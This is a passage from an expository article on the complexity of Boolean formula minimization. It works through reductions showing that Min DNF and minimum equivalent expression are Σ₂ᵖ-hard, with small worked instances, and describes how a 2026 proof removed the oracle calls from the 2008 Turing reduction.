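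Jaakkola uses a more symmetric form, in which the input is a list of satisfiable 3-DNFs whose OR is always true, and the question is whether k of them suffice. We can reach this form by adding D to the list and raising the limit from k to k + 1. Every cover must include D, because only D covers the assignments on which every cᵢ is true. The terms of D may be too long for a 3-DNF, but the selector trick shortens them by replacing a term abcd with abv ∨ ¬vcd, where v is a new variable. Longer terms need repeated splits, each with its own new variable. The splitting preserves which sets of the original literals are implicants and which covers are complete. It also shows that Shortest Implicant Core stays Σ₂ᵖ-hard when every term has at most three literals.

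### From literals to terms

The second reduction has to convert the number of literals in an implicant into the size of a DNF. The covering form suggests how. Let C = {c₁, …, cₙ} be an implicant of D, where renaming variables allows us to assume that every cᵢ is a variable without a NOT, and write ¬C for ¬c₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬cₙ. Consider the DNF

(D ∧ ¬C) ∨ ¬c₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬cₙ.

This is a wasteful way of writing ¬C, but suppose a DNF must contain D ∧ ¬C for some other reason. If we keep the one-literal terms ¬cᵢ only for a subset C′ of C, the function stays the same exactly when D is true wherever C′ is true and C is false. Since C implies D, this is equivalent to C′ being an implicant of D. The smallest number of terms ¬cᵢ we can keep is therefore the size of the smallest implicant of D contained in C.

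The rest of the construction forces every equivalent DNF to contain D ∧ ¬C, which adds a known amount to the DNF's size. Dick and Umans (2009) give a clean version in *Improved inapproximability factors for some $\Sigma_2^p$ minimization problems*. It follows Umans's earlier proof closely and differs mainly in the marker variables z.

Multiply D ∧ ¬C out into satisfiable terms s₁, …, sₘ. There are at most n times as many of them as D has terms. Let r be log₂ m, rounded up, and introduce 2r new variables z₁, …, z₂ᵣ. Give every term sₕ its own set Sₕ of exactly r of them. At least 2ʳ ≥ m such sets exist, so there are enough. Introduce m further variables a₁, …, aₘ. The DNF that the reduction produces, here called E, contains two kinds of terms:

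- for each h, the marked term sₕ′, which is sₕ together with all the z's in Sₕ;
- for each cᵢ in C and each j from 1 to m, the term u(i, j) = ¬cᵢ ∧ aⱼ ∧ z₁ ∧ … ∧ z₂ᵣ.

G denotes the OR of the marked terms alone. When all the z's are true, the markers make no difference, so G is just D ∧ ¬C. If some aⱼ is also true, E has the form of the wasteful DNF above. Each aⱼ switches on its own copy of the terms ¬c₁, …, ¬cₙ.

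**Claim.** C contains an implicant of D with at most k literals exactly when E has an equivalent DNF with at most m(k + 1) terms.

*From an implicant to a small DNF.* Let C′ be the implicant. The small DNF keeps all m marked terms and keeps u(i, j) only if cᵢ is in C′, so it has at most m + mk terms. Removing terms can only turn the output from true to false, so we only need to check assignments that make a removed term u(i, j) true. Under such an assignment, cᵢ is false, and aⱼ and all the z's are true. If some literal of C′ is false, the kept term for that literal and the same j is true. If every literal of C′ is true, then D is true, and because cᵢ is false, D ∧ ¬C is true. Some sₕ is therefore true, and sₕ′ is also true because all the z's are true.

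*From a small DNF to an implicant.* Let F be any DNF equivalent to E with at most m(k + 1) terms, none of them contradictory. This direction takes more work because the terms of F may have nothing in common with those of E.

1. *At least m terms of F imply G.* For each h, take an assignment that makes sₕ true, makes the z's in Sₕ true and the other z's false, and makes every a false. E is true there, so some term tₕ of F is true. Since all the a's are false, tₕ contains no a without a NOT. It follows that tₕ implies G. On any assignment that makes tₕ true, one can switch all the a's to false without making tₕ false. Then E is true but every u(i, j) is false, so G is true, and G doesn't depend on the a's. Next, tₕ must contain every z in Sₕ, or one could switch a missing one to false, leaving fewer than r true z's, and then no term of E is true. It can't contain any other z without a NOT.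 So tₕ displays exactly the set Sₕ, and because these sets are all different, t₁, …, tₘ are m different terms.
2. *The other terms all contain some aⱼ and some ¬cᵢ.* Discard every term that implies G. At most mk terms remain. Each contains some aⱼ without a NOT, since otherwise the argument in step 1 would show that it implies G. Each also contains some ¬cᵢ, because every term of E does. If a remaining term had none, one could make it true with all of C true, and E would be false.
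3. *One copy is cheap.* Label each remaining term with one such pair (i, j). There are m values of j and at most mk terms, so some j occurs in at most k labels. Fix this j, and let C′ be the set of all cᵢ for which (i, j) is a label. It has at most k literals.
4. *C′ is an implicant of D.* Suppose not. Then some assignment makes C′ true and D false, and because C implies D, it makes some cᵢ false. Set all the z's to true, aⱼ to true and the other a's to false. Now u(i, j) is true, so E is true. But F is false. The discarded terms imply G, and G implies D, which is false. A remaining term labeled with a different copy contains an a that is false, and one labeled with copy j contains the negation of a literal in C′, which is true. This contradicts the equivalence of E and F. ∎

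The argument also shows that if the smallest implicant inside C has K literals, the minimum number of terms is exactly m(K + 1).

### The tiny instance, continued

For D = ¬wp ∨ ¬wqy ∨ ¬wpq ∨ wp ∨ wq and C = {p, q}, multiplying D by ¬p ∨ ¬q leaves four satisfiable terms. So m = 4 and r = 2, and there are four z's and four a's. The table below lists the terms of E.

| Terms | Number |
|---|---|
| p¬q¬w z₁z₂ | 1 |
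| ¬pqy¬w z₁z₃ | 1 |
| p¬qw z₁z₄ | 1 |
| ¬pqw z₂z₃ | 1 |
| ¬p aⱼ z₁z₂z₃z₄, for j = 1, …, 4 | 4 |
| ¬q aⱼ z₁z₂z₃z₄, for j = 1, …, 4 | 4 |

E has 12 terms and can be reduced to the target of m(k + 1) = 8. The last four terms can be removed because p alone is an implicant of D. Whenever one of these four is true, q is false. If p is also false, the ¬p term with the same aⱼ is true. If p is true, either p¬q¬w z₁z₂ or p¬qw z₁z₄ is true, depending on w.

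Deleting the four ¬p terms instead would change the function, because no other term in the table is true when q = 1, p = w = y = 0, and every z and every a is true.

If we had started from φ = xy ∨ ¬x¬y, for which no x works, m would again have been 4, but neither p nor q alone would have been an implicant. The minimum for this false statement would have been 12 terms, compared with 8 for the true one.

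### What goes wrong without each gadget

The z markers ensure that D ∧ ¬C needs exactly m terms, however redundant D is. Without them, p¬q¬w and p¬qw in the example would merge into p¬q, and three terms would suffice instead of four. In general, finding the number of terms needed would itself be a DNF minimization problem, so we would not know what bound to set in the reduction.

Without the factor ¬C, 2m terms would always be enough, whatever the implicants of D are. Suppose the marked terms came from D itself. When all the z's and some aⱼ are true, E would then be equivalent to D ∨ ¬C, which is always true because C implies D. The single term aⱼ ∧ z₁ ∧ … ∧ z₂ᵣ could therefore replace all n terms of copy j. Dick and Umans leave out ¬C in the variant that only allows deleting terms from the given DNF, because the new term can't be added there.

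For an exact count of terms, the same proof works with a single a and the bound m + k in place of m(k + 1). Dick and Umans need m copies because they want to show that even approximating the minimum is hard, and with a single a, the fixed m terms would outweigh differences in k. The copies also help in going from counting terms to counting literals.

### From terms to literals

Min DNF, as defined here, bounds the number of literal occurrences. Dick and Umans observe that if the terms of D have constant length, every term in their construction has length proportional to log m, and no term of an equivalent DNF can have fewer than log₂ m literals. The number of terms therefore determines the size up to a constant factor. This is enough for their result because they start from instances with a large gap between yes-cases and no-cases.

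For the exact problem one can use more copies instead. Let L be the total number of literals in s₁, …, sₘ, and take L + 1 variables a instead of m. Each u(i, j) has 2r + 2 literals. If C contains an implicant of D with k literals, the small DNF from the first half of the proof has size at most

B = L + mr + (L + 1) · k · (2r + 2),

and this B is the bound that the reduction sets.

Now let F be an equivalent DNF of size at most B. Its terms t₁, …, tₘ contain at least r literals each. Each term that doesn't imply G contains some aⱼ and some ¬cᵢ, as before. It also contains all 2r of the z's. Some assignment makes the term true and G false. Some u(i, j) must be true under that assignment, so all the z's are true. If the term lacked one of the z's, switching that z to false would leave the term true but make every u(i, j) false, and G would stay false because its terms contain no negated z's.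 So each of these terms has at least 2r + 2 literals.

Subtracting the mr literals in t₁, …, tₘ from B leaves at most L + (L + 1) · k · (2r + 2) literals for the other terms, so there are fewer than (L + 1)(k + 1) such terms. Some copy j has at most k of them, and the proof continues as before. Writing the marked part more compactly could save F at most L literals, which is fewer than one extra literal in the implicant adds across the L + 1 copies. In the tiny instance L is 13, so there are 14 copies. E has size 189, and the question is whether it has an equivalent DNF of size at most 105.

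This completes the proof that Min DNF is complete for Σ₂ᵖ under many-one reductions.

The theorem implies a limit on proving lower bounds that coNP-hardness alone does not. A polynomial-time checker with a SAT oracle can easily confirm that two formulas are equivalent. Suppose it could also verify a short certificate for every true statement of the form "no DNF of size at most k is equivalent to φ". Then the complement of Min DNF would be in Σ₂ᵖ. Because Min DNF is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, Σ₂ᵖ would equal Π₂ᵖ and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. So even with a perfect equivalence test, some correct lower bounds on DNF size probably have no short certificate that can be checked efficiently.

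### How much guessing does it take?

Shortest Implicant Core restricts the search to literals of C. Shortest Implicant is the same problem without this restriction. Given a formula and a number k, the task is to decide whether the formula has an implicant of at most k literals. The difficulty depends on the form of the input.

The claim about ψ covers all implicants, not just those inside some C, so Shortest Implicant is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the formula can have any shape. It is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete for circuits, since every formula is a circuit and the same upper bound holds.

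Shortest Implicant appears to be easier for DNFs. One can't just drop C, because the DNF D from the first reduction has the two-literal term {w₁, p₁} as an implicant whatever φ is. Schaefer and Umans list Shortest Implicant for DNFs as complete for GC(log² n, coNP), a class between coNP and Σ₂ᵖ. Its problems have the Σ₂ᵖ form "there is a u such that for all v", but u may have only about log² n bits.

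A counting argument shows that so few bits suffice. Let D be a DNF with m terms, none of them contradictory, and let I be a shortest implicant. Once all the literals in I are true, D is true on every assignment to the remaining variables. A term with d literals outside I is true on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of these assignments. The m terms together must cover all the assignments, so some term t has at most log₂ m literals outside I. Since t is itself an implicant, I is no longer than t, so I also has at most log₂ m literals outside t. One can therefore describe I by naming t, at most log₂ m literals to remove from it, and at most log₂ m to add. Naming a term or a literal takes about log n bits, so the whole description takes about log² n.

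With a million variables and a million terms, this description takes fewer than 900 bits, while an arbitrary set of literals takes about 1.6 million. Because log² n bits have only about n to the power log n possible values, an algorithm with a SAT oracle could try them all in slightly more than polynomial time. If the problem were Σ₂ᵖ-complete, every problem in Σ₂ᵖ, including Min DNF, could also be solved in slightly more than polynomial time with a SAT oracle.

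The argument's comparison of lengths fails for Shortest Implicant Core because t need not be a subset of C, so the shortest implicant inside C may be much longer than t.

Fixing k also limits the guess in Shortest Implicant Core. If C has n literals, there are at most about nᵏ subsets. This number is polynomial for any constant k, which puts the problem in coNP, because one falsifying assignment for each subset certifies a no-answer. But the list of assignments grows quickly, and for n = 1,000 and k = 5 it has more than 8 trillion entries. In *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Reductions to SAT*, de Haan and Szeider (2014) asked whether this growth can be avoided by translating the problem into a single SAT instance in time f(k) times a fixed power of the input length, for some computable function f. They proved the problem complete for a class of problems for which nobody has found such a translation,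 and for which there is evidence that none exists.

To match subsets with assignments, their proof uses one literal for each existential variable instead of the pairs p and q. It first modifies φ so that φ is true unless exactly k of these variables are true. A subset of k literals then stands for the assignment that makes just those k variables true. If the "for all y" part holds for this assignment, the subset is an implicant, because switching any further variable to true makes the modified φ true. De Haan and Szeider obtained the same hardness when k is instead the number of literals to remove from C. So even removing a few literals from a long implicant seems to require more than a single call to a SAT solver.

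## How was the result extended to formulas of any depth?

The proof for Min DNF inspects the terms of a competing DNF one by one. A formula of arbitrary shape has no such list of terms, and it can share literals in ways that a DNF can't. In the tiny instance from the previous section, the 28 terms ¬p aⱼ z₁z₂z₃z₄ and ¬q aⱼ z₁z₂z₃z₄ accounted for 168 of the 189 literals. Factoring them gives

(¬p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (a₁ ∨ … ∨ a₁₄) ∧ z₁ ∧ z₂ ∧ z₃ ∧ z₄,

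which computes the same function with 20. Doing without ¬q saved 84 literals in the DNF. Here it saves one, and a clever rewriting of the other terms might save more than that. The copies no longer make the size of the implicant visible in the size of the formula.

### A lower bound inside every reduction

A reduction to MEE produces a formula and a size bound. If the original answer is "yes", it is enough to exhibit one equivalent formula within the bound. If the answer is "no", the proof must show that no formula within the bound, whatever its shape, computes the same function. Such lower bounds on formula size are hard to prove, which Buchfuhrer gives as one reason why completeness proofs for minimization problems were so hard to find. In 2006, Umans and two coauthors had proposed even the depth-three case (an OR of ANDs of ORs) as a challenging first step that might require the advanced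 techniques used to prove lower bounds for small-depth circuits.

But a reduction can get by with a weak lower bound. The weakest one is that a formula must contain every variable on which its output depends. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2011), in *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas*, need little more than this to reduce equivalence to minimization. For ordinary formulas, their idea comes down to the following. Given H₁ and H₂, let s be the size of H₁, take s + 1 new variables t₁, …, tₛ₊₁, and form

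G = (H₁ ∧ H₂) ∨ [(H₁ ∨ H₂) ∧ t₁ ∧ … ∧ tₛ₊₁].

If H₁ and H₂ are equivalent, G is equivalent to H₁, which has size s. If they are not, some assignment makes exactly one of them true, and under that assignment G is true only when every t is true. Every formula for G therefore contains all s + 1 t's. So G has an equivalent formula of size at most s exactly when H₁ and H₂ are equivalent.

This shows only coNP-hardness. The proof for the second level uses the same kind of simple lower bounds, but the main difficulty is that its formula contains a DNF whose minimum size is unknown.

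### The first advance: parallel access to NP

Until 1997, the best known lower bound for MEE was coNP-hardness. Hemaspaandra and Wechsung then proved that MEE is hard, under many-one reductions, for parallel access to NP, where an algorithm asks all its NP questions at once. One problem in this class is deciding whether a graph's largest clique (a set of vertices that are all adjacent to one another) has an odd number of vertices. The algorithm asks, for every possible s, whether there is a clique of size s, then checks whether the largest s with a "yes" answer is odd.

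Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *Raising NP Lower Bounds to Parallel NP Lower Bounds*, note that the class stays the same if the algorithm asks its questions one at a time but is limited to about log n of them. To replace a batch of questions with about log n sequential ones, the algorithm first uses binary search to find the number c of questions in the batch with the answer "yes". This works because whether at least j of them have the answer "yes" is itself an NP question. One last NP question is then enough: are there c questions in the batch, each with a certificate for "yes", such that the original algorithm accepts when exactly these have the answer "yes"?

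Riege and Rothe explain that the main tool behind the 1997 result is a lemma Klaus Wagner had proved ten years earlier. The lemma uses lists of formulas in which all the satisfiable ones come before all the unsatisfiable ones. A problem is hard for parallel access to NP if every such list can be translated into an instance of the problem whose answer is "yes" exactly when the number of satisfiable formulas is odd.

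Parity is enough because the questions in a batch can be replaced by formulas, an odd number of which are satisfiable exactly when the algorithm accepts. For each j, let Sⱼ be the statement that at least j questions in the batch have the answer "yes". Let Pⱼ be the statement that either Sⱼ₊₁ holds, or some j questions have the answer "yes" and the algorithm rejects when exactly these do. These are all NP statements, so each can be translated into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true. In the order S₀, P₀, S₁, P₁, …, each statement follows from the next, so the true ones come first. If exactly c questions have the answer "yes", then S₀, …, S_c and P₀, …, P_{c−1} are true, P_c is true exactly when the algorithm rejects, and all later statements are false. The number of true statements is therefore 2c + 1 if the algorithm accepts and 2c + 2 if it rejects.

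Parallel access to NP contains NP and coNP but lies inside Σ₂ᵖ ∩ Π₂ᵖ. After 1997, it was still conceivable that about log n queries to a SAT solver could decide MEE.

### One formula and four shortcuts

Buchfuhrer and Umans (2008), in *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization*, closed the gap, up to the kind of reduction. They start from Succinct Set Cover, with a DNF D on variables v₁, …, vₘ, x₁, …, xₙ that at most k of the literals ¬x₁, …, ¬xₙ may help to cover every assignment. All n literals are always enough in the instances they use, so k < n in every case of interest. Their central formula is

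D ∨ [z ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬xₙ)],

where z is a new variable. When z is false, it computes D. When z is true, it computes the union of all the sets. If k of the literals are enough for a cover, one can delete the others from the bracket. The hope is that a smallest equivalent formula always consists of a smallest formula for D, a single z, and a smallest cover.

The hope is false as it stands, because D ∨ z is also equivalent. When z is true, the central formula accepts everything, so the bracket is unnecessary. Buchfuhrer and Umans therefore change D so that it rejects the assignment that makes every variable true. They replace the original DNF, D₀, with D₀ ∧ N, where N is ¬v₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬vₘ ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬xₙ, which is true exactly when some variable is false. From here on, D stands for D₀ ∧ N written as a DNF. None of the ¬xᵢ covers the all-true assignment, so if D₀ rejects it too, the answer is immediately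 "no". Otherwise, the question is now whether D and k of the ¬xᵢ together cover every assignment except the all-true one.

This repair allows a new shortcut, N ∧ (z ∨ D₀), which is equivalent to the central formula but whose size does not depend on covers. To block it, the reduction adds literals ¬y₁, ¬y₂, … to the bracket, where the y's are new variables that do not occur in D. Suppose all the v's and x's are true, z is false, and some y is false. The output should be false because D is false, but D₀ is true. A formula of the unwanted shape is correct in such cases only if both of its factors contain all the y's, and with enough y's that makes it too large.

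Two more shortcuts remain. The bracket could contain v's, since a single ¬v₁ might cover as much as many of the ¬xᵢ do. z could also occur in several places, and then there might be no separate part that computes D. The remedy for both is to make each occurrence of these variables add more to the formula's size.

### How to make a variable expensive

Each variable y has a positive whole-number weight w(y), and the weighted size of a formula is the total weight of its variable occurrences. In MEE, every occurrence counts as 1, so the reduction imitates weights by expansion, which replaces y everywhere with an AND of w(y) new copies, y₁ ∧ … ∧ y_{w(y)}. By De Morgan's rules, ¬y then becomes an OR of the negated copies.

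By the weighting lemma, the minimum size of a formula equivalent to the expanded version of F equals the minimum weighted size of a formula equivalent to F.

One half is immediate: expanding a formula of weighted size s gives a formula of size s. For the other half, take a smallest formula equivalent to the expanded F. For each variable, keep the copy that occurs least often and set all the other copies to true. An AND of copies in which all but one are true has the value of the remaining copy, so what is left computes F. If the kept copy of y occurs t times, each of the w(y) copies occurred at least t times, for a total of at least t · w(y). This is exactly what t occurrences of y contribute to the weighted size. The weighted size of what is left is therefore at most the size of the formula one started with. ∎

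For example, if y has weight 3 and its copies occur four, two and five times, they contribute 11 to the size. Keeping only the second copy leaves two occurrences, each of weight 3, which contribute 6.

The 2008 proof uses the second half of the lemma, which Jaakkola states as an equality. The expansion writes out every copy, so the weights must be at most polynomial in the length of the input.

### The reduction, step by step

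The reduction is an algorithm for Succinct Set Cover that may call an oracle for MEE.

1. Give every v weight n + 1 and every x weight 1. Use the oracle to find u, the minimum weighted size of a formula equivalent to D. By the lemma, this means asking whether the expanded D has an equivalent of size at most s, for various s.
2. Form E = D ∨ [z ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬xₙ ∨ ¬y₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬yᵤ₊ₙ)]. Give every y weight 1 and z weight 2u + k + n + 1.
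3. Ask the oracle whether the expanded E has an equivalent of size at most 4u + 2k + 2n + 1, and return its answer.

If there is a cover with k literals, the intended formula meets this bound exactly. Its parts add up as follows, with u = 5, n = 3 and k = 1 as an example:

| Part of the intended formula | Weighted size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a smallest formula for D | u | 5 |
| one occurrence of z | 2u + k + n + 1 | 15 |
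| k literals ¬xᵢ and all the literals ¬yᵢ | k + (u + n) | 9 |
| total | 4u + 2k + 2n + 1 | 29 |

A DNF with these parameters is D = ¬v ∨ ¬x₁, on the variables v, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Since v has weight 4, u is 5. To cover everything except the all-true assignment, D needs both ¬x₂ and ¬x₃, so for k = 1 the answer should be "no". The best formula for E is

¬v ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ [z ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬y₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬y₈)],

with weighted size 5 + 15 + 10 = 30, one more than the bound. Nothing smaller is possible, because the output depends on every variable and each occurs only once. For k = 2 the weight of z rises to 16 and the bound to 31. The same formula now has size 5 + 16 + 10 = 31, and the answer is "yes".

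### Why a small formula must contain a cover

For the other direction, let ψ be any formula equivalent to E with weighted size at most 4u + 2k + 2n + 1, and assume that every NOT is directly in front of a variable. The goal is to find a cover of at most k literals in ψ. Buchfuhrer's proof splits into cases by where z is in ψ. A shorter argument, adapted from Jaakkola's 2026 proof, follows the path from z to the top of ψ.

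1. *z occurs exactly once, without a NOT.* Two occurrences would weigh 4u + 2k + 2n + 2, one more than the bound. On the other hand, when y₁ is false and all the v's, x's and other y's are true, D is false and the output equals z, so z must occur without a NOT. All the other literals together weigh at most 2u + k + n.

2. *The path.* On the way from z to the top gate of ψ, each gate combines the path with one other subformula. Call this side formula γ if the gate is an OR and σ if it is an AND. None of the side formulas contains z. If switching z changes the output under some assignment, every γ must be false there and every σ true, because a true γ or a false σ would fix the value of its gate whatever z is. In E, switching z changes the output whenever D is false, except when all the v's, x's and y's are true.

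3. *The exception.* Under the all-true assignment, the output is false even when z is true. Some σ must therefore be false, or the value of z would get through to the top. Could some γ be true here? Switch any one of the y's to false. D stays false, so by step 2 every γ is now false and every σ true. Both the γ and the σ in question have changed their value, so both contain that y. As this holds for every y, the two side formulas together weigh at least 2(u + n). But the limit is 2u + k + n, and k < n. So every γ is false here too.

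4. *The split.* Every γ is now known to be false whenever D is false. Let α be the OR of all the γ's and β the AND of all the σ's. Then ψ is equivalent to α ∨ (z ∧ β), which has the same size. If some γ is true, D is true and so is ψ. If all are false, the OR gates on the path just pass on the value from below, while the AND gates add the σ's as further conditions.

5. *The bill.* With z false, α alone has to compute D, so it weighs at least u. That leaves at most u + k + n for β. By step 3, β is false under the all-true assignment and becomes true when one switches any single y to false. It therefore contains all u + n of the y's, and at most k is left for everything else in β. No v fits, because each weighs n + 1. At most k of the x's do.

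6. *The cover.* Suppose that D and the literals ¬xᵢ for the x's in β fail to cover some assignment to the v's and x's other than the all-true one. Then D is false there, and all the x's in β are true. Set the y's to true as well. By step 2, β is true. But every variable in β has the value true, just as under the all-true assignment, where β is false. This is a contradiction, so these literals complete a cover. ∎

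All the lower bounds here are trivial except the one on α, which holds by the definition of u. The odd-looking numbers come from two steps of the proof. Step 3 needs more than u + k of the y's, and u + n is enough because n > k. Step 1 needs z to weigh more than the rest of the intended formula, which has size u + k + (u + n).

The argument relies on z having only one path to the top, so it fails for circuits, where a single z may have many.

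### The price of asking for u

The number u determines how many y's there are, the weight of z and the final bound. D is an arbitrary DNF, and nobody knows how to compute the minimum size of a formula for it without solving the kind of problem the reduction is supposed to prove hard. This construction needs the exact value. If the final bound is too high by even one, there is room for an extra ¬xᵢ, and some no-instances get the answer "yes". If the bound is too low, yes-instances get the answer "no".

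The reduction therefore uses the oracle to find u by binary search. This takes about log₂ s queries, where s is the size of the expanded D, or about 20 queries if s is a million. One more query decides the original instance. This makes it a Turing reduction rather than a many-one reduction, which would have to write down the last query without the earlier answers.

Buchfuhrer points out that the questions can all be asked at once. The reduction prepares a final question for every possible value of u, submits these together with the questions that determine u, and then uses the final answer for the correct u. But this is still a Turing reduction, because it selects among many answers. Few natural problems seem to need this extra freedom in their hardness proofs, as Buchfuhrer remarked. A many-one reduction did not appear until 2026.

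The weaker kind of reduction is good enough for many purposes. If a polynomial-time algorithm with a SAT oracle could decide MEE, it could replace the MEE oracle in the reduction, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The 1997 result had left open the possibility of such an algorithm, and this reduction rules it out under the usual assumption that the hierarchy does not collapse.

Turing-completeness also limits certificates for lower bounds. Suppose every true statement "no formula of size at most k is equivalent to φ" had a short certificate that a polynomial-time checker with a SAT oracle could verify. When a small equivalent formula exists, the formula itself is a certificate. One could then certify a no-answer to Succinct Set Cover by listing all the questions in the reduction, their answers, and a certificate for each answer. That would put the complement of Succinct Set Cover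 in Σ₂ᵖ, and the hierarchy would again collapse to its second level. So the limit on certificates that the previous section derived for DNFs holds for formulas of any shape, even though the reduction here is a Turing reduction.

### Formulas of fixed depth

The same reduction works for any fixed d ≥ 3 when the given formula and the equivalent formulas it is compared with are limited to d layers of gates. The layers alternate between AND and OR, and a gate can have any number of inputs. The 1998 theorem covers depth two.

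This construction starts at depth three because the expansion turns every ¬v in a term of D into an OR of copies, so an OR of ANDs becomes an OR of ANDs of ORs. The intended formula for E also fits into three layers, except for the part for D, which may use all d. Splitting ψ does not add a layer. If the top gate of ψ is an OR, α is an OR of subformulas that were already inputs of OR gates, so α has depth at most d.

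The proof needs one adjustment. Replacing v by an AND of copies in a formula of depth d might add a layer, so one can't freely switch between weights and copies. Instead, one merges only the copies of z and keeps the copies of each v separate. There are n + 1 copies of each v, and β can contain at most k of them, so at least one copy of each v is missing from β. In step 6, one makes v false by setting only a missing copy to false.

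The smallest formula of depth d might have an AND at the top, and Buchfuhrer handles this possibility by considering two cases. In the first, an OR at the top always allows a formula at least as small, so nothing more is needed. In the second, there is a fixed formula G whose depth-d equivalents with an AND at the top are all larger than the smallest one with an OR. The reduction then takes the formula F in question and ORs it with |F| + 1 copies of G, each on its own new variables, where |F| is the size of F. An AND at the top would now require at least one extra literal per copy, which is more than |F| in total, so a smallest formula has an OR at the top. The proof doesn't need to determine which case holds for a given d, because a suitable reduction exists in both.

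Schaefer and Umans recorded both results in their compendium within months. They still listed the version in Garey and Johnson's book as open. That version also allows the connective → ("implies"), but this makes no difference when size is measured by literal occurrences, since a → b and ¬a ∨ b contain the same number of them.

### A bottom layer of parity gates

Chip designers also work with formulas that have an OR at the top, ANDs below it, and XOR gates at the bottom. An XOR gate is true when an odd number of its inputs are true. One XOR gate can compute the parity of ten variables, whereas a DNF needs 512 terms of ten literals each. Every DNF is a formula of this kind, but the hardness of Min DNF doesn't carry over automatically, because the XOR gates may allow a smaller equivalent formula.

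Buchfuhrer (2008), in *The Complexity of SPP Formula Minimization*, proved that minimizing sums of pseudoproducts (SPPs), which are ORs of ANDs of XORs, is also complete for Σ₂ᵖ under Turing reductions. The proof again starts from Succinct Set Cover, but z can't occur only once. If it did, a single pseudoproduct (an AND of XORs) would have to compute the OR of all the ¬xᵢ, and it can't compute even ¬a ∨ ¬b. Each XOR amounts to a linear equation over the bits 0 and 1, and a system of such equations has either no solutions or a power of two of them, while ¬a ∨ ¬b is true on three assignments.

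Buchfuhrer therefore attaches a block Z = z₁ ∧ … ∧ z_ℓ to each literal separately,

D ∨ (Z ∧ ¬x₁) ∨ … ∨ (Z ∧ ¬xₙ),

and turns the weights around. Each zᵢ has weight 1, while each x weighs kℓ, as much as k whole blocks, and each v weighs 2k²ℓ. Copies of a heavy variable now form an XOR instead of an AND, so that they fit into the bottom layer. If τ is the minimum weighted size of D, which again takes oracle calls to find, the final bound is τ + k(k + 1)ℓ. That is enough for D and k terms of the form Z ∧ ¬xᵢ.

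The lower bound also uses linear algebra. An AND of XORs that computes z₁ ∧ … ∧ z_ℓ needs at least ℓ XORs, because fewer than ℓ linear equations in ℓ unknowns can't have exactly one solution. If every zᵢ in a small formula shared all its XORs with heavier variables in at least one AND that accepts an input outside D, the formula would need so many mixed XORs that their weight alone would exceed the bound. So for some zᵢ, every AND that accepts an input outside D contains an XOR that includes zᵢ and no variables other than z's. Setting this zᵢ to false and the other z's to true makes all these ANDs false. The remaining ANDs compute D and weigh at least τ, which leaves too little weight for the ANDs that became false to contain more than k of the x's.

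Buchfuhrer's thesis leaves open the case in which each XOR gate may have only a fixed number of inputs. This restriction is popular in practice, but it rules out the weighting trick, which needs XORs of many copies. Buchfuhrer also remarks that the Turing reduction would be unnecessary if each xᵢ could outweigh the entire part that computes D. But the xᵢ also occur in D, so making them heavier makes D heavier too.

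## How did the 2026 proof remove the oracle calls?

The 2008 reduction needs its oracle calls because the final bound depends on u, the unknown minimum weighted size of the DNF D, and making the xᵢ heavy enough to outweigh u would also make D heavier.

Jaakkola's note of October 27, 2026 separates two roles that ¬xᵢ had in the 2008 construction. There, ¬xᵢ was one of the sets available for the cover, and its presence in the final formula recorded that the cover uses this set. The note instead represents each set by a formula θᵢ and uses a new variable pᵢ, which occurs in none of the θ's, to record whether the cover uses that set. The new variables can have arbitrarily large weights because the number of times a smallest formula must contain them is known in advance.

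### What a many-one reduction adds

Unless the hierarchy collapses, the Turing reduction from 2008 already rules out polynomial-time algorithms for MEE, even ones with a SAT oracle.

Turing reductions can't distinguish a problem from its complement. Every problem in Σ₂ᵖ had a Turing reduction to MEE, and therefore also to the complement of MEE, the Π₂ᵖ problem of whether every formula of size at most k differs from φ on some input. A many-one reduction preserves the order of the quantifiers. It turns each statement of the form "there is a u such that for all v" into a single claim that a small equivalent formula exists. If every problem in Σ₂ᵖ also had a many-one reduction to the complement of MEE, Σ₂ᵖ would equal Π₂ᵖ.

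Many-one reductions are also the usual standard for defining Σ₂ᵖ-hardness, as in *Linear Objective Problems* (2026), a paper on optimization problems in which one party moves first and another responds. By that definition, nobody had shown MEE to be Σ₂ᵖ-hard before the note. In 2008, Buchfuhrer had listed finding a many-one reduction among the most natural open problems, along with the circuit version.

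### The construction

The proof starts from the symmetric covering problem in the section on DNFs. Its input is a number k and satisfiable 3-DNFs θ₁, …, θₙ whose OR is always true, and the question is whether some k of them already have an OR that is always true. We call such a selection a cover. The answer is "yes" for k ≥ n and "no" for k = 0, so we assume 1 ≤ k < n.

Give every θᵢ its new variable pᵢ, here called its tag, and add two more new variables, q and r. Then form

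η = ¬p₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬pₙ

τ = (p₁ ∧ θ₁) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ θₙ)

δ = η ∧ τ

φ = δ ∨ (r ∧ (¬q ∨ η)).

In words, η is true if some tag is false, and τ is true if some θᵢ and its tag are both true. Let b be the total size of the θ's. The weights are as follows.

| Variable | Weight |
|---|---|
| the variables in the θ's | 1 |
| each tag pᵢ | W = b + 1 |
| q and r | M = (3n + 1)W |

So one tag outweighs all the θ's together, and one occurrence of r or q outweighs everything else in φ, which comes to 3nW + b = M − 1. The reduction expands φ into copies, as in 2008, and outputs it with the bound

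K = 2M + (2n + k)W + b.

The weighting lemma implies that the expanded formula has an equivalent of size at most K exactly when φ has an equivalent of weighted size at most K. The output's size stays polynomial. The weighted size of φ is 2M + 3nW + b, so 100 formulas of total size 1,000 become one formula with 903,902 literal occurrences.

### What each part does

Since δ implies η, the variables r and q divide the behavior of φ into three cases:

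| r | q | φ computes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | δ |
| 1 | 0 | true |
| 1 | 1 | η |

The cover matters in the last row, where φ has to compute η. There δ is already true on some of the assignments that make η true, so the bracket only has to supply the rest. If all the tags of a cover are true and some other tag is false, then some θᵢ in the cover is true whatever values the remaining variables have, so τ and δ are true as well. The bracket is therefore needed only when some tag of the cover is false. It can omit ¬pᵢ for every tag outside the cover, so a smaller cover gives a smaller bracket.

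The rest of the construction blocks ways of saving more than that.

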